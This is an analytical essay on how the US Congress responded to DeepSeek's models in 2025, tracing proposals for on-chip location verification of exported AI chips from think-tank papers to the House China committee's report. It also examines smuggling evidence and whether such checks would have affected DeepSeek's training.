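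Even a rough location can still be useful for detecting smuggling. Tim Fist, a former engineer who worked on several of the early proposals, told Reuters in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would let it set aside chips that were very unlikely to have left their permitted country and investigate the rest.

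### From inspections to electronic checks

Fist had started with a much less technical proposal. In October 2023, he and Erich Grunewald wrote *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They thought smugglers would bring only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips into China that year, but a determined effort could bring in thousands or tens of thousands a year. BIS couldn't tell whether this was happening because it had no reliable record of where chips were supposed to be. Fist and Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported chips and inspect a random sample.

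The sample could be small. Suppose buyers outside the United States hold a million controlled chips and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 99 per cent chance of being where it should be. The chance of finding all 229 chips in a random sample in place is 0.99²²⁹, or about 10 per cent. So 229 inspections would give BIS about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing, and repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. BIS made about 1,000 checks on buyers of all kinds of goods in 2021.

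Fist and Grunewald suggested that BIS could check the chosen chips without requiring owners to let inspectors in. It could tell owners to mail the chips to the nearest American commercial office, with a deadline too short for anyone to bring them back from China. Like the delay check, this would use travel time to limit how far away the chips could be.

That same month, alongside its new rule, BIS asked for ideas for hardware features that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such features from the controls. The request concerned how chips were used rather than where they were, but it gave companies and researchers a reason to work on security features, which might allow sales that BIS would otherwise block.

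Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers developed the idea in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024. They argued that the export rules were hard to enforce and covered so many harmless buyers that they hurt American companies. Their main proposal was an operating licence, which a protected part of the chip would check for. The chip wouldn't work without a valid licence, so the authorities could disable a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its licence. This would require much more of the hardware than a delay check does. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough, and recommended that the White House set up a working group to get such mechanisms into all controlled data-centre chips.

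Four months later, Brass and Aarne published a narrower paper, which covered how to find out whether a chip was in a forbidden country but not the licence. Software might be able to do this on chips that Nvidia was already selling. They suggested that chip companies try it first on the chips most at risk of diversion.

On 11 December 2024, fifteen days before DeepSeek released V3, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri brought these ideas together in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). They listed country-level location verification among the measures ready for immediate use, while other hardware controls needed more research. To encourage companies to adopt it, they suggested that BIS normally approve sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips had secure location verification, and normally refuse them if they didn't.

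Before DeepSeek, supporters of location checks offered them partly as a way to avoid wider export bans. They addressed most of their requests to the White House, the Commerce Department and the chip companies. Fist and Grunewald wanted Congress to give BIS about $57 million more a year, but none of the four papers asked Congress to make location checks compulsory.

### The smuggling reports of 2024

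In the summer of 2024, American news organisations published several investigations into the smuggling of banned Nvidia chips. The Wall Street Journal described an underground network on 2 July, and The New York Times reported on smugglers and front companies on 4 August. The Times found a vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million, according to AI Frontiers. The Information, a technology news site that later reported on smuggled chips at DeepSeek, described the trade as an industry.

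CNAS describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller. The smuggler kept the chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then sent them to China. An inspection visit shows only where chips are that day. A landmark server could repeat its check every week, and after the move the chips would have either taken longer to reply or stopped replying.

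In January 2025 members of Congress had vivid examples of smuggling, but nobody had a good count of how many chips were reaching China this way. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) announced an estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024, but it came out in June 2025, after Congress had already taken up the issue. Even the low end of that range is well above what Fist and Grunewald had guessed for 2023.

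### What Congress had done by January 2025

The Senate Appropriations Committee had noticed the research. In July 2024 it approved a bill to fund the Commerce Department, and the accompanying report included a section about on-chip mechanisms for export control. CNAS notes that the report directed the department to study whether these were feasible and report back. A committee report doesn't have the force of law, and the bill got no further than the Senate's calendar, according to Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024).

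Other members were working on a gap that location checks leave open, which is that Chinese users can reach chips remotely through cloud services. In April 2024, eight months before V3, Representatives Mike Lawler, Jeff Jackson, Rich McCormick and Jasmine Crockett, two Republicans and two Democrats, announced the Remote Access Security Act, which aimed to limit China's use of American cloud computing services. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

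Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, became the main advocate of location checks in the House. He is a physicist who has designed computer chips and, according to his office's *Science and Technology*, first programmed neural networks in the 1990s. He also sat on the House task force on AI. Its final report, published in December 2024, listed export controls among the subjects it hadn't fully explored, Elkind reported for Fox News.

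It is harder to say when Foster took up chip tracking. On 5 May 2025 he told Reuters that he would introduce a bill within weeks and had gathered enough advice to start detailed talks with chip companies. That suggests some months of preparation, which could have begun before or after DeepSeek's releases. In a talk published at the end of that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), he said he had been campaigning for digital identity documents for five years but did not say when he became interested in chips.

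In the talk, Foster described a version of the delay check in which a trusted device inside the data centre times replies from the chips around it. A chip that replies within 10 microseconds must be within about a mile. He thought a locked-down iPhone could do the job, since satellites can locate it. This would be far more precise than using a landmark in another city, but someone has to install the device and make sure nobody fakes its position. In the longer run, Foster wanted chips to need a licence that expires, with several democracies sharing the power to renew it. He hoped this would force governments to agree on conditions for running powerful AI.

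Foster didn't mention DeepSeek in the talk. His example of smuggling was a data centre in Singapore that passed an inspection by Nvidia and was empty a week or two later, which closely resembles the Malaysian case from 2024. The Wall Street Journal had published its investigation into smuggled chips nearly six months before V3 came out, but *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (Reynolds, 2025) introduced an interview with Foster by saying that reports of smuggled chips had emerged after the news about DeepSeek.

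But Foster had no bill when the new Congress opened in January 2025, and apparently no one else who wanted location checks had one either. When CNAS described lawmakers' interest in on-chip mechanisms in December 2024, it cited only the Senate committee's request for a study.

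## What lawmakers asked for in the first weeks

On 29 January 2025, two days after the crash in Nvidia's shares, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, a job that would put him in charge of BIS. Senators spent much of the hearing on fisheries and rural broadband, but they repeatedly brought up DeepSeek's model.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told Lutnick that his responsibility for export controls "just got a lot bigger yesterday", when an announcement from China had taken $600 billion off the value of an American company. Nvidia's value had actually fallen two days before she spoke, and DeepSeek had released R1 nine days before. Her mistake is a small sign that senators started paying attention when the share price fell, rather than when the model came out.

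Lutnick attributed DeepSeek's success to what it had taken from American companies. He named Meta's openly available models and Nvidia's chips, which he thought DeepSeek had bought in bulk by getting around the rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025). He also accused the company of stealing intellectual property. When John Curtis, a Utah Republican, doubted that China had really built a cheaper and better model, Lutnick answered that "it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it", according to the Office of Senator John Curtis' *China's DeepSeek AI Model is TikTok on Steroids*. He gave no evidence of theft in these exchanges. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, suggested a possible method, distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to someone else's model and trains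 its own model on the answers.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked how the United States could still win if DeepSeek had, as alleged, trained on older chips that complied with the export rules. Lutnick compared export controls to a game of whack-a-mole, in which China finds a new way around each restriction, and said the government should back the controls with tariffs.

Senators also sent Lutnick written questions. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican who chairs the subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, wrote that DeepSeek's reported use of less advanced chips challenged the assumption that controls would slow China down. Lutnick agreed to work with him. His replies to Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), were more guarded. She asked what would happen to the AI Diffusion Rule, and he said he was in no position to predict.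 She pointed out that BIS had the same budget as ten years earlier and twice as many licence requests, and he offered to discuss the right level of funding with Congress. He had promised to be very strong on export controls but hadn't committed to any particular rule.

### The House letter and the H20

On the day of the hearing, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House China committee, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. Trump had ordered a review of the export control system on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and they wanted to influence it. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published, they asked Waltz to consider:

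- a control on the H20 and similar chips, including chips designed for inference;
- a ban on federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models, with exceptions for intelligence and research, and limits on such systems in critical infrastructure;
- tighter controls on shipments through countries where diversion is a high risk, with strict licensing for places like Singapore unless they cracked down on it themselves.

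They also wanted the review to examine why updates to the controls came so late. In a statement quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), Moolenaar went further and called on the government to block DeepSeek from operating in the United States.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi began their case for controlling the H20 with the doubtful claim that DeepSeek's new model had "made extensive use of Nvidia's H20 chip", citing an essay by the researcher Lennart Heim. DeepSeek's V3 paper reports that the model was trained on H800s, and the company later said it had trained R1 on H800s too. The two lawmakers cited the V3 paper in their next paragraph, where they wrote that DeepSeek had also made extensive use of the H800.

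The H20 claim might be true of running the finished model for users, since the H20 suits that work and SemiAnalysis estimated that it made up half of DeepSeek's stock. Waltz could easily have read the sentence as saying that DeepSeek had built its model on a chip Nvidia could still sell to China, which would make an H20 control look like a direct response to R1. But such a control would have come too late to affect the training of V3 or R1, by DeepSeek's account of those runs, even if BIS had imposed it the day Nvidia announced the chip. It could only limit how widely DeepSeek ran its models and what it built next.

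### Warren and Hawley's "export control failure"

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Lutnick on 3 February. They argued that computing power was at least as important for running AI models as for training them, and that China's supply of chips like the H20 would determine how fast its military and police could put AI to use.

The rest of their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), was angrier than the House one. They called it "beyond dispute" that DeepSeek was "an export control failure", and blamed H800 sales and smuggling. They said H800 sales under the October 2022 rule had gone on for so long because Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied against a correction. They also wrote that companies had shipped tens of thousands of restricted chips, such as the H100, to brokers in Singapore and elsewhere, who smuggled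 them into China.

The H800 sales are well documented, but the two senators confused whether they were allowed. Chinese companies could use a loophole to buy the chips in 2023 without breaking any rule. The senators wrote that DeepSeek "should not have been able to acquire" its chips because the chips "are currently prohibited", even though their next sentence explained that the loophole had let Chinese companies stockpile them.

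The lawmakers' smuggling figure is less well supported. They cited a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation and a CNAS paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. But Fist and Grunewald guessed that a few thousand chips at most were smuggled in 2023, and gave tens of thousands only as an upper figure for a determined effort.

Like Cantwell, Warren and Hawley dated R1 to the week of the crash, writing of "last week's release" when the model was two weeks old. Many of their complaints were much older. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had been making advanced chips for Huawei since 2023, in their view in breach of American rules, and the blacklisted computer maker Sugon was reportedly buying American technology through an alias. DeepSeek gave them an occasion to raise all this with an incoming secretary. They made four requests:

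- strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia and other companies wanted Trump to weaken or drop;
- restrict the H20 and equivalent chips;
- issue know-your-customer rules, which would make American companies find out who is really behind an order;
- put CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, on the Entity List and extend controls to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology.

They also asked Lutnick to review how DeepSeek got its chips, and to hire senior BIS staff with no background in the industry or in lobbying. The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025), which first reported the letter, called it a "populist appeal". Written questions for Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's nominee to run BIS, later cited the letter again, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

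| Request | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, 29 January | Warren and Hawley, 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Control the H20 | Yes | Yes |
| Act on diversion through Singapore | Strict licensing unless Singapore acts | Asked what Lutnick would do |
| Strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule | No | Yes |
| Know-your-customer rules | No | Yes |
| Limit government use of Chinese AI | Yes | No |
| Blacklist more Chinese chip companies | No | Yes |
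| Chip-level verification | No | No |

None of the four lawmakers asked for a way to check a chip after its sale. Know-your-customer rules come closest because they are also meant to curb smuggling, but sellers apply them before shipping. They would help stop Sugon from ordering under another name but would do little about a buyer who looks respectable, installs the chips in Malaysia and moves them to China a month later. Requiring licenses for Singapore has the same limit, since BIS decides on an application before the chips leave.

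In the first week after the crash, the lawmakers who reacted fastest to DeepSeek turned to chip limits, licences and blacklists, the controls they already knew. They did not ask for location verification, although CNAS had recommended it seven weeks before the House letter. Warren and Hawley cited Fist and Grunewald, who had proposed random inspections, but only as evidence of smuggling.

### Bills against DeepSeek itself

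Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill on 29 January that would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. It would also bar American companies from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. His office presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, which also mentioned the fall in technology shares.

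Hawley's bill went far beyond chips. Its ban on importing Chinese AI technology, read plainly, would cover R1, which anyone could download. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) warned that the bill would hurt the American technical lead it was supposed to protect. By mid-2026, the latest step recorded in WTFVote's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* was still the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

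A narrower bill attracted far more support. On 7 February, eleven days after the crash, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced it to ban DeepSeek from federal employees' government devices. U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) lists 17 original cosponsors, including LaHood, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi. With Gottheimer, the bill's backers were 12 Democrats and six Republicans. They had a precedent, since the government already banned TikTok from federal devices (Brown, 2025, *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*).

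The sponsors were concerned about data. DeepSeek stores users' information on servers in China under its privacy policy, and LaHood argued that the Chinese Communist Party could use it. Trump seemed less worried, and called DeepSeek "a good development" and a cheaper way to use AI, according to Scripps News' *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns*. Gottheimer and LaHood later asked governors to ban DeepSeek from state devices and networks, as described in the Office of Representative Darin LaHood's *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*.

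Their bill also stalled and was still with the House Oversight Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 1121 (119th) Congressional Activities*. But by then Congress had passed two smaller bans in the defence authorisation bill, which became law on 18 December 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The first covers the Defense Department. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced by AGORA, gave the department 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, by the hedge fund High-Flyer, or by any company in which High-Flyer owns at least 20 per cent. Contractors also may not use this AI in their work for the department. The secretary of defence can grant waivers, such as for research or for testing the models.

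The other ban covers the intelligence agencies. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* (AGORA) gave the director of national intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek app from their national security systems, again with exceptions for research and national security. The same ban had appeared earlier in a House intelligence bill, according to the U.S. Congress.

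The defence ban is mandatory only for AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer's affiliates. For other companies, the secretary only has to consider issuing guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) overstates the ban's scope by describing it as covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. Neither ban covers the rest of the federal workforce, which Gottheimer and LaHood had wanted to include.

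DeepSeek's influence is clearest in these provisions because lawmakers had no reason to propose banning its app before it became known. The provisions keep its software off some American government systems but don't affect which chips it can get. However, sponsors Gottheimer, LaHood, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were also among the eight House members who introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and *LaHood, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Office of Representative Darin LaHood, 2025) named DeepSeek as a reason for the bill.

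### Had the controls failed?

Members who wanted tighter controls had to explain why further limits would work better when a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite more than two years of US restrictions on AI chips. Moran had raised this objection in a written question. Witnesses argued over it at two House hearings, before a Science subcommittee on 8 April ("DeepSeek: A Deep Dive") and a Judiciary subcommittee on 7 May.

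Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, the harshest critic, told the Judiciary subcommittee that export controls had "utterly been futile up to this point", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*. He argued that China kept advancing by using loopholes, third countries and subsidies, while American companies had to comply and lost customers. He concluded that the controls and the AI Diffusion Rule did more economic harm than good.

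Jensen cited much the same evidence as Warren and Hawley, who had also complained of loopholes and third countries and called the result a failure. They wanted to close the gaps, but he wanted to rethink the policy. They disagreed about whether the government could close the gaps at a reasonable cost, and DeepSeek's success with H800s doesn't settle that question. BIS closed the H800 loophole with a single rule, but took a year to do it.

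Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, raised a different objection at the April hearing. She said a technological cold war would benefit nobody, because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better", according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. DeepSeek's papers offer some support for this, since its engineers put great effort into working around the H800's slow links. Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) reports that witnesses also warned against dismissing Chinese progress as imitation, a warning that is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's talk of theft.

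A company that has learned to do more with 2,000 chips could do even more with 20,000. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could adopt them. If the controls pushed DeepSeek to become efficient, that is a drawback of the policy, but it has to be weighed against what DeepSeek could have built with all the chips it wanted.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had made the opposite case in their January letter. They relied mainly on DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the American "embargo on high-end chips" a serious obstacle. The translation they cited came out in November 2024, a month before V3, so Liang wasn't making excuses for a disappointing model or playing down a success. He had some reason to complain in public, since a company short of chips might hope for help from its government. Still, it would be odd for him to name the embargo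 as a main problem if DeepSeek could easily get around it. His remark shows that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but not how much further the company would have got without them.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a fuller version of this argument at the May hearing. She said the controls were a "huge success", or at least showed signs of becoming one, although the government had applied and enforced them imperfectly. She said DeepSeek had trained its model on chips it imported during a 2023 gap in the controls that BIS had since closed, so the company could no longer buy such chips. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, seemed to agree, and suggested that the government might have to require companies with access to the most powerful chips to work with it on security.

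On this view, the controls take effect with a delay. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on chips it already had, and the shortage would show in later models. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence so far counts against it. DeepSeek apparently used Blackwell chips for V4, whether smuggled or rented abroad, so closing the H800 gap had not confined it to worse chips.

Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, also defended the idea of controls but was much harder on the officials who wrote them. CyberScoop reported that he asked the April hearing to consider where China's industry would be if American policy had been different. He criticised the timing of the controls, saying that agencies argue over whether to launch a surprise attack or no attack and then "compromise on attack without the surprise", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control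 Authorities*.

He gave two examples. One was the H800, which officials had failed to foresee when they barred the H100. The other was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Officials signaled in July 2024 that they planned to restrict it but didn't issue the rule until December. By then Huawei had stockpiled enough to last several years.

Allen thought the government already had the legal powers it needed, but that BIS lacked money. Adjusted for inflation, its budget had fallen since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while its work had become much harder. He knew of no better investment in national security than strengthening it. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned that foreign companies may sell China what American companies can't. Allen replied that winning over allies takes a long time, while forcing them to comply could lead their companies to redesign their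 products to avoid American parts.

Allen and Toner gave the same account of the H800s and agreed on most of the policy. Allen stressed that the export controls should never have had a gap, while Toner emphasized that it had since been closed. Allen's account fits the evidence on V3 and R1 best, because it explains how DeepSeek could have trained both models without smuggling chips. It also means that calling DeepSeek an export control failure, as Warren and Hawley did and as Jensen could have done, gives little guidance on what to do next.

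If the lesson was that BIS writes its rules too late, the remedy was quicker rules and a larger budget, not a tracking system. Location checks would help only with smuggling, the part of the DeepSeek story with the least evidence. But Congress was now hearing from people who favoured such checks. Tim Fist, who had recommended location verification in the CNAS paper of December 2024 and now worked at the Institute for Progress, testified on 8 April alongside Allen, Stoyanovich and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute.

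## The House China committee's report of April 2025

On 16 April 2025, eight days after the Science subcommittee's hearing, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi published the House China committee's report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. In January they had responded to DeepSeek with a letter asking for chip limits and stricter licensing. Now they also wanted companies to build location checks into some exported chips. This proposal was one sentence long, the eighth of ten items under the first of two recommendations, but it linked the alarm about DeepSeek to older proposals for chip-level verification.

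### What the four findings rest on

The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, slants its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, very probably copied American models, and appears to run on restricted Nvidia chips. Only the finding about copying draws heavily on the committee's own investigation.

The House Select Committee on the CCP met American AI executives, who had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had distilled their models. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases. OpenAI is well placed to know because it can see who uses its service, but it competes with DeepSeek, and the committee published only an extract from its statement. The committee called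 the copying "unlawful", but the only rule it quoted was OpenAI's terms of use.

The committee also used Chinese corporate filings to trace DeepSeek's ownership. Liang Wenfeng controls a partnership in Ningbo that owns 99 per cent of the company. This does not show that the state controls DeepSeek. The committee pointed to looser ties as evidence of state influence, such as DeepSeek's place in a subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou.

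The committee relied on outside researchers for its evidence on data and censorship. Researchers at Feroot Security found links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, in the code of DeepSeek's login page. The committee conceded that the extent of the data transmission "remains unconfirmed", but still concluded that the app was a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. It also reported that DeepSeek changed or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 per cent of cases. That figure came from a test that Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models, published the day after the stock market crash.

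The committee didn't count DeepSeek's chips itself. It relied on press stories about smuggling and on an estimate of 60,000 chips from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. Its chip finding left out two caveats from that article: DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading as well as AI. Patel and colleagues also explained how DeepSeek had got so many chips: "The lag in export controls is the key." The committee used their estimate but put more weight on what it called growing evidence of a coordinated effort to import banned chips.

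CyberScoop noted that several of the report's claims had already circulated for months. The committee stated them more strongly when it repeated them. House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) applied the 85 per cent censorship figure to all of DeepSeek's responses, and described the 60,000 chips DeepSeek was thought to have as chips it had reportedly used to develop its model. The Democrats' version, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), repeated the chip claim but left out the censorship figure and a charge of "corporate complicity" against Nvidia.

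In a July letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that its April report had detailed how H20s "directly enabled the development" of R1. The April report lists H20s among DeepSeek's chips and recommends restricting them, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek used them to develop R1.

### The ten items

Most of the ten items under the first recommendation were new since the January letter.

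| Item | Request | In the January letter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More money for BIS to analyse and enforce export controls | No |
| 2 | Keep the chip controls and extend them to chips like the H20; widen controls on chipmaking equipment, with help from Japan and the Netherlands | H20 only |
| 3 | Control remote access to data centres and clusters that use American chips, and to models trained on them | No |
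| 4 | Have BIS define sensitive AI models by what they can do, such as helping to create weapons, as well as by computing operations | No |
| 5 | Reward and protect people who report export violations | No |
| 6 | Consider making chip and equipment companies track end users and report them to BIS | No |
| 7 | Scrutinise exports to places like Singapore, work with foreign police and prosecute more cases | Partly |
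| 8 | Require on-chip location verification for certain export licences | No |
| 9 | Write security standards to protect American AI developers from theft and distillation | No |
| 10 | Ban federal purchases of Chinese AI models and their use on government devices | Purchases only |

The government acted on part of item 2 before the report was published, by telling Nvidia on 15 April that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. The second recommendation, on avoiding strategic surprise, includes monitoring China's progress towards highly advanced AI and identifying the smuggling networks that matter most to it.

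Item 8 would direct BIS to make companies install "on-chip location verification capabilities in order to receive an export license" for restricted chips going to any country with a high risk of diversion to China. This is firmer than item 6, which would only have the government "consider" tracking end users, but it would not cover sales that need no licence or chips that companies have already exported. The committee did not specify who would run the checks, how often, or what would happen to a buyer whose chips failed.

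Items 1, 5 and 6 deal with the same problem in other ways. In the case of the smuggler who bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company and moved them to China after an inspection, item 6 would have given BIS the shell company's name as the end user. Under item 5, an employee who saw movers empty the racks could have reported it for a reward. With location checks, the chips would have responded more slowly or stopped responding, even if nobody reported the move. BIS would still have needed staff to investigate, which is the purpose of item 1.

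A company's name on file is of little use once the company no longer exists. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald described shell companies that relabel chips, ship them to China and disappear. The article presents location verification as an answer to BIS's shortage of resources, and the checks could save inspectors many wasted trips. But Congress couldn't treat item 8 as a cheap replacement for item 1, because a failed check only gives BIS a place to start looking.

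The whistleblower programme was closest to becoming law. Six days before the report, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create such a programme, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips*, 2025). Fines on violators would pay for the rewards. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Rounds's office (*Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*).

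### Where item 8 came from

The committee footnoted its findings heavily but cited no sources for its recommendations. Its leaders hadn't mentioned location verification in their January letter, so they probably took it up between then and mid-April.

The principle of item 8, that a buyer's access to chips should depend on a location check, was already in a federal rule when Congress first took notice of DeepSeek. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued five days before DeepSeek released R1, included one kind of advance approval for data centres, called National Validated End User status. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS made this status depend on whether the applicant could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named delay-based checks as one possible method.

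The think tanks had proposed something similar. IAPS wanted chip companies to try location checks first on chips at high risk of diversion, and item 8 uses nearly the same test to choose countries. The CNAS paper of December 2024 is closer still because it tied the checks to licensing, but it presented its proposals as a way to balance security with American competitiveness and warned that the existing controls could become too burdensome. The House committee kept the licence condition but left out the easier approvals that CNAS had proposed for companies in return. It also asked for wider chip controls, so location checks were added to the restrictions they were supposed to make less necessary.

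Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, is a possible link. His *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), prepared for the Science subcommittee's hearing on 8 April, cited the paper to show that existing security features could already help track whether someone had smuggled a chip. But he was speaking to a different committee, only eight days before the China committee published its report, and he raised the subject to argue for research funding. He warned that the features were vulnerable to physical attack and never asked for a licence condition.

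Bill Foster's office is another candidate. When Foster described his planned bill to Reuters on 5 May, Krishnamoorthi, a fellow Illinois Democrat, called location verification "one creative solution we should explore". This was oddly tentative, since he had recommended making it compulsory three weeks earlier. Moolenaar was firmer, saying that his committee had strong support in both parties for requiring it and that the technology already existed. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company tracked its own AI chips across its data centres. But Google owns both the chips and the buildings, and doesn't have to worry about a customer trying to fool it.

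Foster may well have discussed the idea with the committee, but no published evidence shows that he or Fist supplied item 8. The wording points most strongly to CNAS and BIS as the likely sources. Both had tied location checks to permission to export before R1 came out, so the idea already existed when DeepSeek gave the committee a reason to write a report.

### Would location checks have stopped V3 or R1?

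DeepSeek says that it trained both V3 and R1 on H800s. A location check would almost certainly not have flagged those chips, because they were allowed to be where they were.

The committee's figures support the same conclusion. DeepSeek could have bought most of the 60,000 chips lawfully. A location check would most naturally have targeted the 10,000 H100s, a sixth of the total. Even if BIS had kept DeepSeek from getting any of them, the company would still have had 10,000 H800s, nearly five times as many as it used for V3. If the work had divided perfectly among those H800s, they could have finished V3's training in about 12 days.

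Item 8 might not have caught the H100s either, because it applied to future licences and the chips had already left the factory. If DeepSeek rented them in a foreign data centre, a location check would have correctly shown that they were outside China. If smugglers brought them in through Singapore, a licence condition would have helped only if the sale to Singapore needed a licence, and in January Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were still asking for strict licensing there.

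The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for exports to more countries, but it also had a gap. According to rebuilding.tech, one exception allowed each company in a middle-tier country to receive up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent a year. Two such companies could together have bought more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3, without needing the licence that item 8's condition was attached to.

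Item 8 makes more sense as a precaution against DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek had H800s and H20s because of gaps in the rules that BIS was closing. Nvidia has never been allowed to sell full Blackwell chips to China, so a location check that found one there would reveal a violation. As the lawful supply shrinks, smuggled chips make up a larger share of the chips a Chinese developer can add, and location checks become more useful.

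DeepSeek also showed that a developer can do a lot with relatively few chips. It trained V3 on about 2,000, and Grunewald told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment could contain 10,000. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four every year. At that rate, about 500 chips could do in late 2025 what took DeepSeek 2,000 in late 2024.

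DeepSeek may have beaten even that trend. Fist compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability that reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. By his figures, training Claude in the same time as V3 would have taken ten times as many H800s. He thought V3 was close to the usual rate of progress, but a fourfold improvement each year comes to only about 2.5 times over eight months.

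Efficiency makes each smuggled chip more valuable and enforcement harder. If 500 chips are enough to train a useful model, BIS has to catch much smaller shipments. But by the time that is possible, a model at V3's level would be well behind the best, and a company trying to catch up would still want far more than 500 chips. Location checks are therefore more likely to slow a developer that needs tens of thousands of smuggled chips than to stop one that needs only a few hundred.

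Later events partly support the case for location checks. In February 2026 Bill Huizenga, who chairs a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee, opened a hearing on enforcement by citing a report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). DePue's analysis of V4 later supported the claim about Blackwells, but it couldn't show whether the chips were in China. If DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, the relevant recommendation was item 3, on remote access. Location checks also wouldn't stop China from lawfully buying large numbers of advanced chips or getting around the controls through the cloud, both of which the House Select Committee on the CCP itself found in a later report.

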